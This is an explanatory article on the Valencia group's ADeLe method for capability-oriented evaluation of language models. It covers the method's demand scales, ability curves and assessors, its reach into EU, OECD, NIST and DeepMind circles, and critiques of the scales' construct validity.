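# The Valencia group's capability-oriented AI evaluation: its influence and its critics

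## What does the Valencia group propose?

Most evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) test systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report the share that a system gets right. A group of researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, with colleagues elsewhere, think evaluators should not rely on this score. They propose capability-oriented evaluation, which infers a system's capabilities and treats them as properties of the system that do not depend on the mix of questions. Their fullest attempt is ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), a method and a collection of 16,108 labelled questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) presented it in the *Nature* paper *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. So far it covers large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

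### The people

The group is based at VRAIN, the university's AI research institute. Its central figure, José Hernández-Orallo, is on partial leave from his Valencia professorship and is now director of research at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, also at VRAIN, co-wrote much of the work described below. Lexin Zhou, first author of the *Nature* paper, lists affiliations with VRAIN, Princeton, Cambridge and Microsoft Research Asia. Another collaborator, Schellaert, completed a doctorate at Valencia in 2025 with a thesis on AI evaluation as a prediction problem.

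"The Valencia group" is therefore a loose label. Seven of the *Nature* paper's 26 authors give VRAIN as an affiliation, and the partner institutions describe the method's origin differently. Cambridge Judge Business School, in *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, credits the University of Cambridge with leading the study. Microsoft, in *ADeLe*, presents the method as the work of Microsoft researchers in collaboration with Princeton and Valencia. *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release on the research-news service AlphaGalileo, calls it joint work. An earlier Microsoft post, *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, mentions support from one of the company's grant programmes. The ideas behind ADeLe have a longer history in Valencia than the method does, but the method itself came from several institutions.

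### Performance and capability

The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That score can't be used to predict which problems the model will solve, let alone how well it will do on another contest. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of score performance, which depends on both the system and the questions. They distinguish it from capability, which is a property of the system alone.

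Their best illustration uses Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, and about 3,800 questions in which knowledge of the natural sciences is the main difficulty. The model gets 62% of them right. Now take the 699 questions at the hardest level and add each one to the test 500 times over. The average drops below 40%, although nothing about the model has changed. (It has to drop. The copies outnumber the original questions by about ninety to one, so the new average is practically the success rate on the hardest level.)

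Copying a question makes it neither easier nor harder, so the success rate at each level stays the same. The group plots these rates against difficulty, fits a curve, and defines the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Here the ability is 4.3 both before and after the copying. The model has even odds of success at level 4.3, better odds at level 3, much better odds at level 2 and worse odds at level 5, so it can still fail at questions below 4.3.

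### The ideas before ADeLe

Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* treats the evaluation of natural and artificial intelligence together, and ADeLe's list of capabilities goes back to it. Measurement layouts followed in 2023. These are hand-built statistical models in which a system's hidden capabilities and a task's demands together determine the probability of success, so a researcher can infer the capabilities from the results. The layouts gave interpretable profiles, but Zhou and colleagues concede that experts had to design each model and label the test items, which kept the layouts small.

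Also in 2023, an article in *Science*, "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI", objected to aggregate scores and urged researchers to publish results for each question. "Predictable AI", a preprint from the same year that has since appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that in high-stakes uses, knowing when a system will succeed matters more than raising its average performance in unpredictable ways. In 2024, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and four co-authors published a first *Nature* paper, whose title states its finding: "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable". These papers all call for a way to predict whether a given system will cope with a given question. ADeLe is an attempt to provide one at scale, with a language model doing the labelling that experts used to do.

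### How ADeLe works

The method starts with a list of things that can make a question hard. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven broad capabilities from a taxonomy the group had helped develop to study AI in the workplace. They split some of these into narrower ones and added scales for knowledge and for sources of difficulty that have little to do with thinking. This gives 18 demand scales, plus a separate measure called unguessability.

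| Kind | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental (11) | attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
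| Extraneous (2) | atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before); volume (how much time the task takes a competent person) |
| Outside the 18 | unguessability, from 0 to 100: a multiple-choice question with four options scores 75, a good open question 100 |

The extraneous scales account for ways that test design affects a model's results. Ten easy sums marked as one item are harder to get entirely right than a single sum, but they require no more quantitative reasoning. A model may also answer a familiar question from memory. Without separate scales, these effects would be mixed into the estimates of reasoning or knowledge.

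Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more and gives three example questions for every level. The Sally–Anne test checks whether a child understands that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where Anne has since moved it. It might be at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb for all the scales, each step up should make a correct answer about ten times rarer among people. Formally, a question's level is the lowest number *l* for which a sample of 10^*l* people would contain at least one correct answer 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues write "highest", but the definition only works with "lowest", because larger samples are more likely to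 include a correct answer. They did not test the rule on people, and they leave a proper calibration to later work.

The team sampled 21,996 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, most of them published or used at AI conferences in 2024. They discarded questions with doubtful answer keys or vague wording, and those on which two AI graders disagreed about a model's answer, which left 16,108. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored each question against each rubric separately, reasoning step by step and giving a whole number from 0 to 5, which produced 289,944 labels. On a sample, these agreed well with labels from five of the paper's authors.

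The labels are useful even before any model is tested, because they show what a benchmark contains. Zhou and colleagues require a benchmark to have a wide spread of levels on the scale for any ability it claims to measure (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and to average below 2 on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, depends more on whether a model can find the relevant figures in the material it is given. The team chose these cut-offs itself, and others would give a somewhat different list of failing benchmarks.

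The team ran 15 models on the whole collection: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. All date from early 2025 or before, so the profiles describe systems that newer models have long since surpassed.

For every model and every scale they drew what they call a characteristic curve, which shows the success rate at each demand level. The difficulty here is that hardly any question is hard in only one way. Their solution is to keep a question at level *l* of a scale only if none of its other demands exceeds *l*, so that the scale in view is at least level with the rest. For natural-science knowledge this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. Through the resulting points they fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises:

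P(success at level *l*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*l* − *a*)))

Here *a* is the level at which the chance of success is one half, and *k* sets how steeply the curve drops. Levels with at least 100 questions count equally in the fit, which is why the 500 copies in the earlier example made no difference. Levels with fewer questions count less. The team also pins the curve to zero at an imaginary level 20 and gives that point half of the total weight.

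Strictly, they define ability as the area under this curve from level 0 upwards. For a competent model, this area is almost the same as *a*. For a very weak model, it is somewhat larger than *a*. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues explain in the paper's supplementary information that the area can never be negative, which suits a scale on which zero means "none".

Eighteen such numbers make up a model's ability profile. Among the 15 models, bigger ones generally scored higher on knowledge. The models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and modelling other minds. The finding about modelling other minds needs some caution because it rests on only around 300 questions, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) noted in the paper's preprint.

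Abilities and demands share a scale, so one can compare a model's profile with a benchmark's. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answers 90.5% of GSM8K correctly. On the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems where the demands reach 4 and 5, it gets 13.3%. Both benchmarks test "mathematical reasoning", so someone who saw only one score could form a very high or very low opinion of the model, depending on which score it was.

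### Why ADeLe measures each system alone

Psychologists have long had ways to separate ability from difficulty, mainly item response theory, which estimates every person's ability and every question's difficulty together from a table of who answered which question correctly. They use a related technique, factor analysis, to look for a few hidden traits that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Researchers, including Hernández-Orallo, have applied both to AI.

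Both estimates depend on which other test-takers are in the table. In item response theory, a question counts as hard because many test-takers failed it, so adding stronger models can shift all the estimates. This is tolerable for humans, whose population changes slowly, but new language models appear every few months. Zhou and colleagues point to two factor analyses of language models that were published only months apart. One found three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other found a single general factor. They suspect the results differ because of the choice of models. Standard item response theory also can't be applied to a question that was not in the original table, so it can't predict performance on new tasks.

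ADeLe takes each question's difficulty from the rubrics, so it can profile a system using only that system's answers. Adding a sixteenth model would not change the other 15 profiles. Psychologists rarely work this way because a person will answer perhaps 50 questions, too few to estimate 18 abilities, while a language model will answer 16,000. An earlier method, the linear logistic test model of 1973, also computes difficulty from listed demands and can handle new questions. But it gives each subject one overall ability, and it estimates the weights of those demands from a whole population's answers.

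This independence is only partial, because the levels still refer loosely to people. The rule for selecting questions also makes each curve depend on how demands happen to occur together in this particular collection, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating questions does not change a measured ability, but replacing them with another kind, such as purer questions, might.

### Predicting single answers

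The last component is the assessor, a small separate model that predicts, without running an AI system, whether the system will succeed on a given question. The group proposed the idea in 2022. ADeLe's version is a random forest, a standard technique that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and unguessability as input and outputs a probability of success. Each of the 15 models has its own assessor, trained on that model's right and wrong answers.

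Two measures show how well such a forecaster works. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a better chance to a randomly chosen question that the system got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the system is right. Of all the questions given a 70% chance, for example, the system should answer about 70% correctly. The team measured calibration by sorting the forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better.

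On held-out questions from the same tasks as the training questions (in-distribution), the forest reached an average AUROC of about 0.84. The strongest rival, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that the team had fine-tuned on the full text of the questions, did equally well. The forest was better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.01 against 0.04. Using a benchmark average as a forecast gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5.

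The 0.84 is a mean weighted towards more accurate models. The unweighted mean of the single-model figures in Zhou and colleagues' preprint is about 0.83 for both methods, so the weighting does not create the tie. The forest scored highest on GPT-4o (0.88) and lowest on Davinci-002, an old model without instruction training (0.77). All its scores fall on benchmarks entirely absent from its training data, but its rivals' scores fall further.

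A random forest given these nineteen numbers thus predicts success about as well as a fine-tuned language model given the whole text. This is strong evidence for the labels but weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the forest learns directly from demands and outcomes and never uses the profiles.

### A worked example

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues give a toy example of predicting performance from abilities. A system with four abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) meets a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question needs 4. The supplementary information gives a formula for such comparisons, which subtracts each demand from the matching ability and converts the difference *x* into a probability with the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

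| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The full formula has one more term, for how easy the answer is to guess. The example omits it, partly for simplicity and partly because a completely open question would contribute a zero, which would make the geometric mean zero whatever the abilities are.

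The four probabilities must then be combined into one. If the question is only as easy as its hardest part, the combined probability is the minimum, 0.12, and the system will very likely fail. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four) is 0.52, slightly better than a coin toss, and the ordinary average is 0.67. The same abilities and demands can therefore support a forecast of failure or of success, depending on how far strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, which the two profiles don't specify.

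Zhou and colleagues tried three rules on the real data: the ordinary average, the geometric mean and a compromise between them. The compromise ranked questions best, with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for each of the other two. Its calibration gap was 0.11, about ten times that of the random forest. They present the formula as a simple, readable account of how abilities and demands interact, and recommend trained assessors for better predictions.

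The choice of rule matters more with 18 scales than with four. If a model has a 0.95 chance of success on 17 scales and a 0.12 chance on the last, the minimum is still 0.12, but the geometric mean is now about 0.85 because the 17 high values largely offset the low one.

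## How far have the group's ideas reached governments, safety institutes and AI developers?

People from the group now advise governments and work with AI companies. The case that outsiders rely on its method is much weaker.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the group's influence. A seat on an official body gives a researcher only a chance to be heard. A citation shows that someone found the work worth mentioning. If an agency or company adopts one of the group's concepts, such as the distinction between capability and performance, the group has changed how others think about testing. The strongest evidence would be an outsider using the group's method to evaluate a system or make a decision.

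### The European Union

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities.

Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who both worked on the ADeLe paper, are on the European Commission's list of panel members. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works with them at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge and has written several papers with Hernández-Orallo since 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of the centre, a large share for one research centre. But the other 55 experts, among them Marius Hobbhahn, who heads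 the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, have their own views on how to evaluate models.

The panel's duties overlap with the group's subject. It alerts the AI Office to systemic risks (threats on the scale of whole societies or economies), supports market surveillance, and advises on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. In UPV's *European AI Law* (2026), Hernández-Orallo said he would try to bring "scientific rigour to the assessment of AI capabilities and tendencies". He also wanted the panel to do more to anticipate risks from the most advanced systems and from future superintelligence, but he did not mention ADeLe.

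His appointment doesn't commit the Commission to his methods. Members serve in a personal capacity for a renewable term of 24 months, and the Commission weighed nationality and gender as well as expertise in choosing them. The panel also has other urgent work. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, it discussed loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, so it would have been little help with the incidents or with monitoring.

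Hernández-Orallo has also worked directly with the AI Office. He co-wrote "The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations", a *Science* article that he says the AI Office led. Proportionality means matching the burden of testing to the risk. The article may be his most important link to the EU, because regulators and outside researchers had to agree on a text about evaluation. This collaboration suggests that the AI Office values his advice, but it doesn't show that the office uses demand scales.

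He also supported the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and twice submitted suggestions for improving it. One would have to compare successive drafts to find out whether any were adopted.

### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI. In the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank 71 informal reviewers, including Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and David Stillwell, another ADeLe co-author. Hernández-Orallo says he reviewed parts of the report. Reviewers could comment, but the writing team had full discretion over the content.

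Much of what the report says about testing is consistent with the Valencia group's work. Bengio and colleagues write that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to assess, and that benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. They distinguish capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), as the group does in its recent work. They also describe an emerging "evaluation science" whose supporters want tests that predict performance better.

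The main international review does not treat the group's answer as settled, however. It says that there is "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities", which leaves policymakers to piece together a picture from many benchmarks and sources. By its account, neither ADeLe's list nor any other had become a standard by February 2026, the year after the ADeLe preprint came out. The group can reasonably read this as describing the gap it hopes to fill.

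### The OECD and the Joint Research Centre

The group's connection with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy, is older and has more to do with the group's concepts. The OECD ran a project, AI and the Future of Skills, to work out how to compare what AI can do with what workers can do. Hernández-Orallo took part in one of its expert meetings, and his chapter in the project's first volume, "Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities: What and how to test", sets out a taxonomy of 14 abilities.

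In the same period he and Martínez-Plumed wrote "Measuring the occupational impact of AI" with Songül Tolan, Emilia Gómez and others. The paper links jobs to cognitive abilities, and those abilities to AI benchmarks, so that benchmark progress can give some indication of which jobs AI might affect. It first appeared as a working paper of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, where several of the authors worked.

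In both cases a public body published the group's way of dividing up abilities, which shows more influence than a seat on a committee would. But members of the group co-wrote both publications, so neither shows that officials adopted the idea on their own. The influence also ran the other way, since ADeLe's list of broad capabilities descends from the taxonomy for studying jobs. Questions that interested labour economists therefore helped shape a method for testing language models.

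The OECD has since published its own AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on five-level scales in areas such as language and problem solving. These scales clearly resemble demand levels, but expert panels often arrive at scales with about five steps, and a chapter written for an early stage of the OECD's work is not proof that the indicators' designers used it.

### The United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, set up a consortium of outside organisations in 2024 to work on AI safety. Hernández-Orallo writes that he joined it through VRAIN. The inaugural membership list from NIST (2024) has more than 200 names, including Microsoft and Princeton, but not VRAIN. VRAIN may have joined later, since the list dates from February 2024 and he mentions joining alongside news from that summer.

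Membership in such a large consortium would not mean much by itself, but the consortium's direction may now suit the group better. NIST has renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, given it six task groups on measurement science and evaluation, and invited more organisations to apply. Hernández-Orallo had contact with the agency before the consortium existed, speaking on a panel at NIST's workshop on AI measurement and evaluation in June 2021.

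### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft is the only large AI company that has clearly used the method, but its researchers helped to invent it. In July 2024 Hernández-Orallo visited Xing Xie at Microsoft Research Asia as part of a project under Accelerating Foundation Models Research, the grant programme that supported ADeLe. The collaboration has continued with a new project, AgentGuard.

Microsoft has also promoted the results, saying in its first post on ADeLe that the method had the potential to become a standard framework for research, policymaking and security auditing. In the same post, it credited the prediction system with "approximately 88% accuracy" for popular models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the assessor's AUROC on GPT-4o, which measures ranking. An official who read only the post could easily mistake it for the share of forecasts that were right.

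A developer's use of ADeLe would count as adoption if, for example, it reported ADeLe abilities in a system card (the document that companies publish about a model's capabilities and risks) or delayed a release because a profile revealed a weakness. Microsoft's post describes neither. The team profiled none of Microsoft's models, so the company was not using the method here to make a decision about a model of its own.

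The evidence of a link with OpenAI is that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took part in red-teaming GPT-4, trying to provoke failures in the model so that OpenAI could fix them. The *Financial Times* covered the work in 2023. Red-teaming gave them experience of a leading developer's testing, but it happened well before ADeLe existed.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the most interesting case because its links to the group include people, citations and concepts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They list ten "cognitive faculties" and want evaluators to profile each system's strengths and weaknesses across them. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the proposal in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along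 with a public competition to build the necessary tests.

Ryan Burnell, the first author of the DeepMind framework, used to work with the group. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on capability-oriented evaluation with Hernández-Orallo and was first author of the *Science* article against aggregate scores. He also led the factor analysis that found three abilities underlying language models' results. Burnell and his colleagues thank ten people for feedback on the framework, including Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke, another ADeLe author.

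Burnell and colleagues cite the group twice. They cite a 2019 paper by Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and others on item response theory, which they mention as a more sophisticated alternative to adding up scores. They also cite a 2026 paper by Romero-Alvarado, Hernández-Orallo and others as an example of work on measuring propensities, which their own framework leaves aside. They do not cite ADeLe.

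DeepMind's researchers cited the Valencia group's older work on item response theory but not ADeLe, which the group designed partly to move away from that technique and improve on it.

The two proposals share a general aim, but they differ in most of the details:

| | ADeLe | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 11 elemental and 5 knowledge scales, plus 2 for extraneous difficulty | 10 faculties, including perception, memory and executive functions |
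| Test material | 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks | Varied tasks aimed at specific abilities and kept private |
| Meaning of a score | The demand level at which the system succeeds half the time | The share of a human sample that the system outperforms |
| Role of people | A loose reference point for the levels | Adults with at least an upper secondary education take the same tests |

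The disagreement about test material is serious. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks can't evaluate cognitive abilities reliably. Many are public, so a model may have seen the answers during training, and there are large gaps in areas such as attention, metacognition and social cognition. ADeLe's team had to work with those gaps and had, for example, few questions on modelling other minds. Labelling existing questions more carefully can reveal such a shortage but can't supply the missing questions.

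The group very likely had some influence on DeepMind, given Burnell's history and the thanks to two ADeLe authors. But Burnell led some of the earlier work, and he may have brought as many ideas to the group as he took from it. Burnell and colleagues credit their taxonomy to psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. There is evidence that DeepMind researchers cite the group's work and share its interest in capability profiles, but not that DeepMind has adopted the group's method.

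### Teaching, publicity and an award

Some of the group's influence may come through people who learn its approach and then take jobs elsewhere. Hernández-Orallo runs the International Programme on AI Evaluation: Capabilities and Safety. UPV describes him as the driving force behind the evaluation programme at ValgrAI, a Valencian foundation for AI research and graduate teaching. He also co-founded a monthly digest of AI evaluation news. Courses and newsletters can shape a young field, but their effects are slow and hard to trace.

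The group has also sought an audience among AI safety researchers. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of ADeLe's secondary authors explained the method and argued that it could improve safety. The author especially wanted to extend it to propensities, which could help test whether models have the aims their developers intend. The author also warned readers of a likely bias. Replies and later citations would be better evidence than the post itself of whether the group persuaded anyone.

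In November 2026 Hernández-Orallo received Spain's national computing award, the Premio Nacional de Informática Aritmel. The award comes from a scientific society, the SCIE, and the foundation of the bank BBVA, not from the government. VRAIN (2026) reports that it honours his whole scientific career, including his work on the abilities and limits of AI systems. He took it partly as a sign of how relevant AI evaluation has become. The award is good evidence of his standing among Spanish computer scientists, but not of what governments do with his ideas.

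### Could others have reached the same ideas independently?

Others could have reached similar ideas without the Valencia group, and some did. Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists were asking whether tests measure what they claim to measure and drawing up profiles of separate abilities. An AI researcher who reads that literature may well propose something like capability-oriented evaluation without having heard of the group.

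*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by other researchers at DeepMind, makes several of the same complaints. A test may capture only part of what it is supposed to measure, or its results may not carry over to new situations. Combining several tests into one result can hide the failings of each, which is close to the objection to aggregate scores in the *Science* article of the same year. The paper traces the criticism of narrow tests to two papers from 2021, by Liao and colleagues and by Raji and colleagues. These ideas could therefore have reached Burnell and colleagues by more than one route.

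By 2026, concern about construct validity (whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure) was widespread. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew on a review of 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI. The reviewers extracted 730 separate items from these studies, and construct validity emerged as a key challenge. Because so many researchers share this concern, its appearance in a government report doesn't show who introduced it.

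The same review also found unresolved trade-offs between standard methods and methods fitted to a particular purpose, and between feasibility and complexity. ADeLe is a standard method, since it applies the same 18 scales to every question. Someone can agree with everything the group says about benchmarks and still prefer a test built for one hospital or one kind of cyberattack to ADeLe.

Safety institutes agree on even more general points. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published areas of consensus among an international network of such bodies. Members say evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they design a test, and should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. The Valencia group would agree with both points, as would almost any experimental scientist.

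When someone at Microsoft credits psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, for the company's interest in capabilities, the group may still deserve some of that credit. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), which Hernández-Orallo lists among his own papers, proposed that evaluators move from testing tasks to testing constructs, the underlying qualities that psychologists use to explain and predict behaviour. It is probably the "Microsoft position paper" on psychometrics that Microsoft cites as part of the background to ADeLe.

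Stronger evidence of borrowing would be a feature that a shared background in psychology could not easily explain. For example, an agency that had a language model label existing test questions on scales from 0 to 5, and then placed AI systems on the same scales, would very likely have read Zhou and colleagues. DeepMind's framework has none of these features, and the passages on testing in the *International AI Safety Report* describe the problem without proposing any scales.

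## Do the scales measure the abilities they name?

ADeLe's labels help predict which questions a model will get right. They could do so even if the scale called "logical reasoning" tracked something else, such as how long a question is or how much it looks like an exam. This is the problem of construct validity, and AI testing in general has a poor record on it. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few rigorously evaluated AI capabilities.

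### What counts as evidence

Psychologists still disagree about what validity is. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a strict definition from the psychologist Borsboom and two co-authors, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer easily meets both conditions for temperature, but they can take a very long time to establish for mental abilities. For example, researchers began to propose in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to build the case that the two are connected but distinct.

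Nobody can observe an ability directly, so psychologists predict what it should and shouldn't correlate with, then check. They call the resulting web of evidence a nomological network. A successful prediction is strong evidence only if it would probably have failed had the theory been wrong. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a language model that gets a human-like average on a personality questionnaire. This is almost no evidence of a personality, because human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model that always answers 3 will come close.

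A test should also work in the same way for every group it compares, a property called measurement invariance. In symbols:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the trait, *y* for its true level and *g* for the group. Once we know someone's level of the trait, also knowing their group should not help us predict their answers. For example, two equally outgoing people should be equally likely to call themselves outgoing, whatever their first language.

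### Categories from human psychology

Researchers who give human tests to language models usually assume this condition holds. Sühr and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire a hundred times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive. In people, open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in answers to that item, compared with about 6% in GPT-4. They treated the hundred runs of one model as a population, which they admit is disputable. They conclude that evaluators should stop reading human traits into such results and build tests for AI instead.

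They do not discuss the Valencia group or ADeLe, and their target is somewhat different, since ADeLe doesn't score models against human norms. But part of the argument also applies to ADeLe. Many of its scales have names from human psychology, and 1,931 of its questions, about 12%, come from the parts of the collection built on exams for people, such as the SAT and the law school admission test. Tasks that are demanding for people may not be demanding for a language model.

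Zhou and colleagues can reply that their taxonomy draws on research into animal cognition and on the abilities that AI researchers try to build and test, as well as on classic lists of human abilities. They dropped human constructs such as working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI. An ADeLe ability also doesn't depend on the distribution of human scores, because it isn't a rank among people.

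This answers the complaint about borrowed norms, but invariance remains an open question. For ADeLe, invariance would mean that two models with the same ability profile have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, even if one reasons at length and the other answers at once. Researchers could look for violations in existing results.

The spacing of the levels is also a problem. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues treat the scales as ratio scales, like length in metres, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. Their reason is that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). But the log-odds on the curve they fit are *k*(*a* − *l*), where *a* is the model's ability, *l* is the level and *k* is the steepness. For a model with ability 4 and a steepness of 1, they fall from 2 at level 2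 to 0 at level 4. Doubling the level halves them only when the ability is three times the starting level. "Twice the reasoning ability" therefore has no clear meaning on these scales, although the ability estimates don't depend on this property.

### Labels from a language model

GPT-4o assigned every demand level in ADeLe. Language models may be poor or biased raters, so Zhou and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings. They drew 50 questions for each of the 18 scales, with at least three from every level. Five of the paper's authors rated the questions, with three rating each one. They then met to discuss every question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled the rest by majority vote.

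They measured agreement with the *r*WG index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random rating would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1, random rating scores about 0, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Before the meeting, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for social-science knowledge to 0.91 for three other scales. With six levels, 0.83 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 of a level. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and those the humans settled on at the meeting averaged 0.86. The meeting had already removed many individual slips from the human ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o rates better than a person.

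Agreement can also be high because most questions require little of the ability being rated. For spatio-physical reasoning, 29 of the 50 questions share the same combination of human and GPT-4o ratings.

More fundamentally, agreement shows that people and GPT-4o read the rubric in the same way, but they can share a misreading. One question in the sample concerns a celebrity who is the subject of rumours. If she stays silent, the public will believe them, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The reader must pick the statement that follows. The human raters and GPT-4o all put this question at level 5 for mind modelling, the top of the scale, yet it is a logical dilemma that one can solve without thinking about anybody's mind. By the team's rule of thumb, fewer than about three people in 10,000 should be able to answer a level-5 question, which is hard to believe of this one. GPT-4o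 answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and acknowledge that both sets of raters may have been wrong.

The raters had also co-written the paper, and their team had revised the rubrics while trying them out on people and language models, so some of the agreement came from how the rubrics were developed. A stricter check would use qualified outsiders who had not worked on the rubrics.

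Where GPT-4o and the human consensus differed by two levels or more in rating a question, Zhou and colleagues report only cases in which GPT-4o gave the higher level. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied-science knowledge, while the humans rated it at 0, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues count such successes as evidence for GPT-4o's ratings because, they say, it had rated the questions as easier. By their own definition, a higher level means a harder question, so the successes support the human ratings.

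GPT-4o is both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, so its rating errors might coincide with its wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues correlated the two and found an average of −0.06, but this average combines positive and negative correlations that cancel out, ranging from −0.35 to 0.38 on single scales. With 50 questions per scale, we would expect about one of the 18 correlations to fall beyond 0.28 in either direction by chance, and five do. The rating errors may not be harmless, particularly for attention, mind modelling and applied science.

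The labels are at least stable. When the team shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o label them again, the old and new labels agreed at 0.92. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, matched the human consensus nearly as well as GPT-4o did, so the labels aren't peculiar to one model. But two models trained on much the same text could still share a bias.

A language model could safely replace human raters here only if it agreed with independent experts and its errors were small and did not lean in one direction. Even then, Zhou and colleagues point out, human ratings are not a gold standard. Human test results would be a better standard. Predictions from the rule of thumb about how rare a correct answer should be could easily fail, and the team could test them by giving a sample of questions to ordinary people. Two of the paper's authors work at the Educational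 Testing Service, which has long experience with this kind of data.

### Overlap between the scales

The eighteen scales may not measure eighteen different abilities. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and their data give it some support. Two of the correlations between scales exceed 0.8, and both involve the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. This scale tends to rise and fall with the logical reasoning scale and the critical thinking scales.

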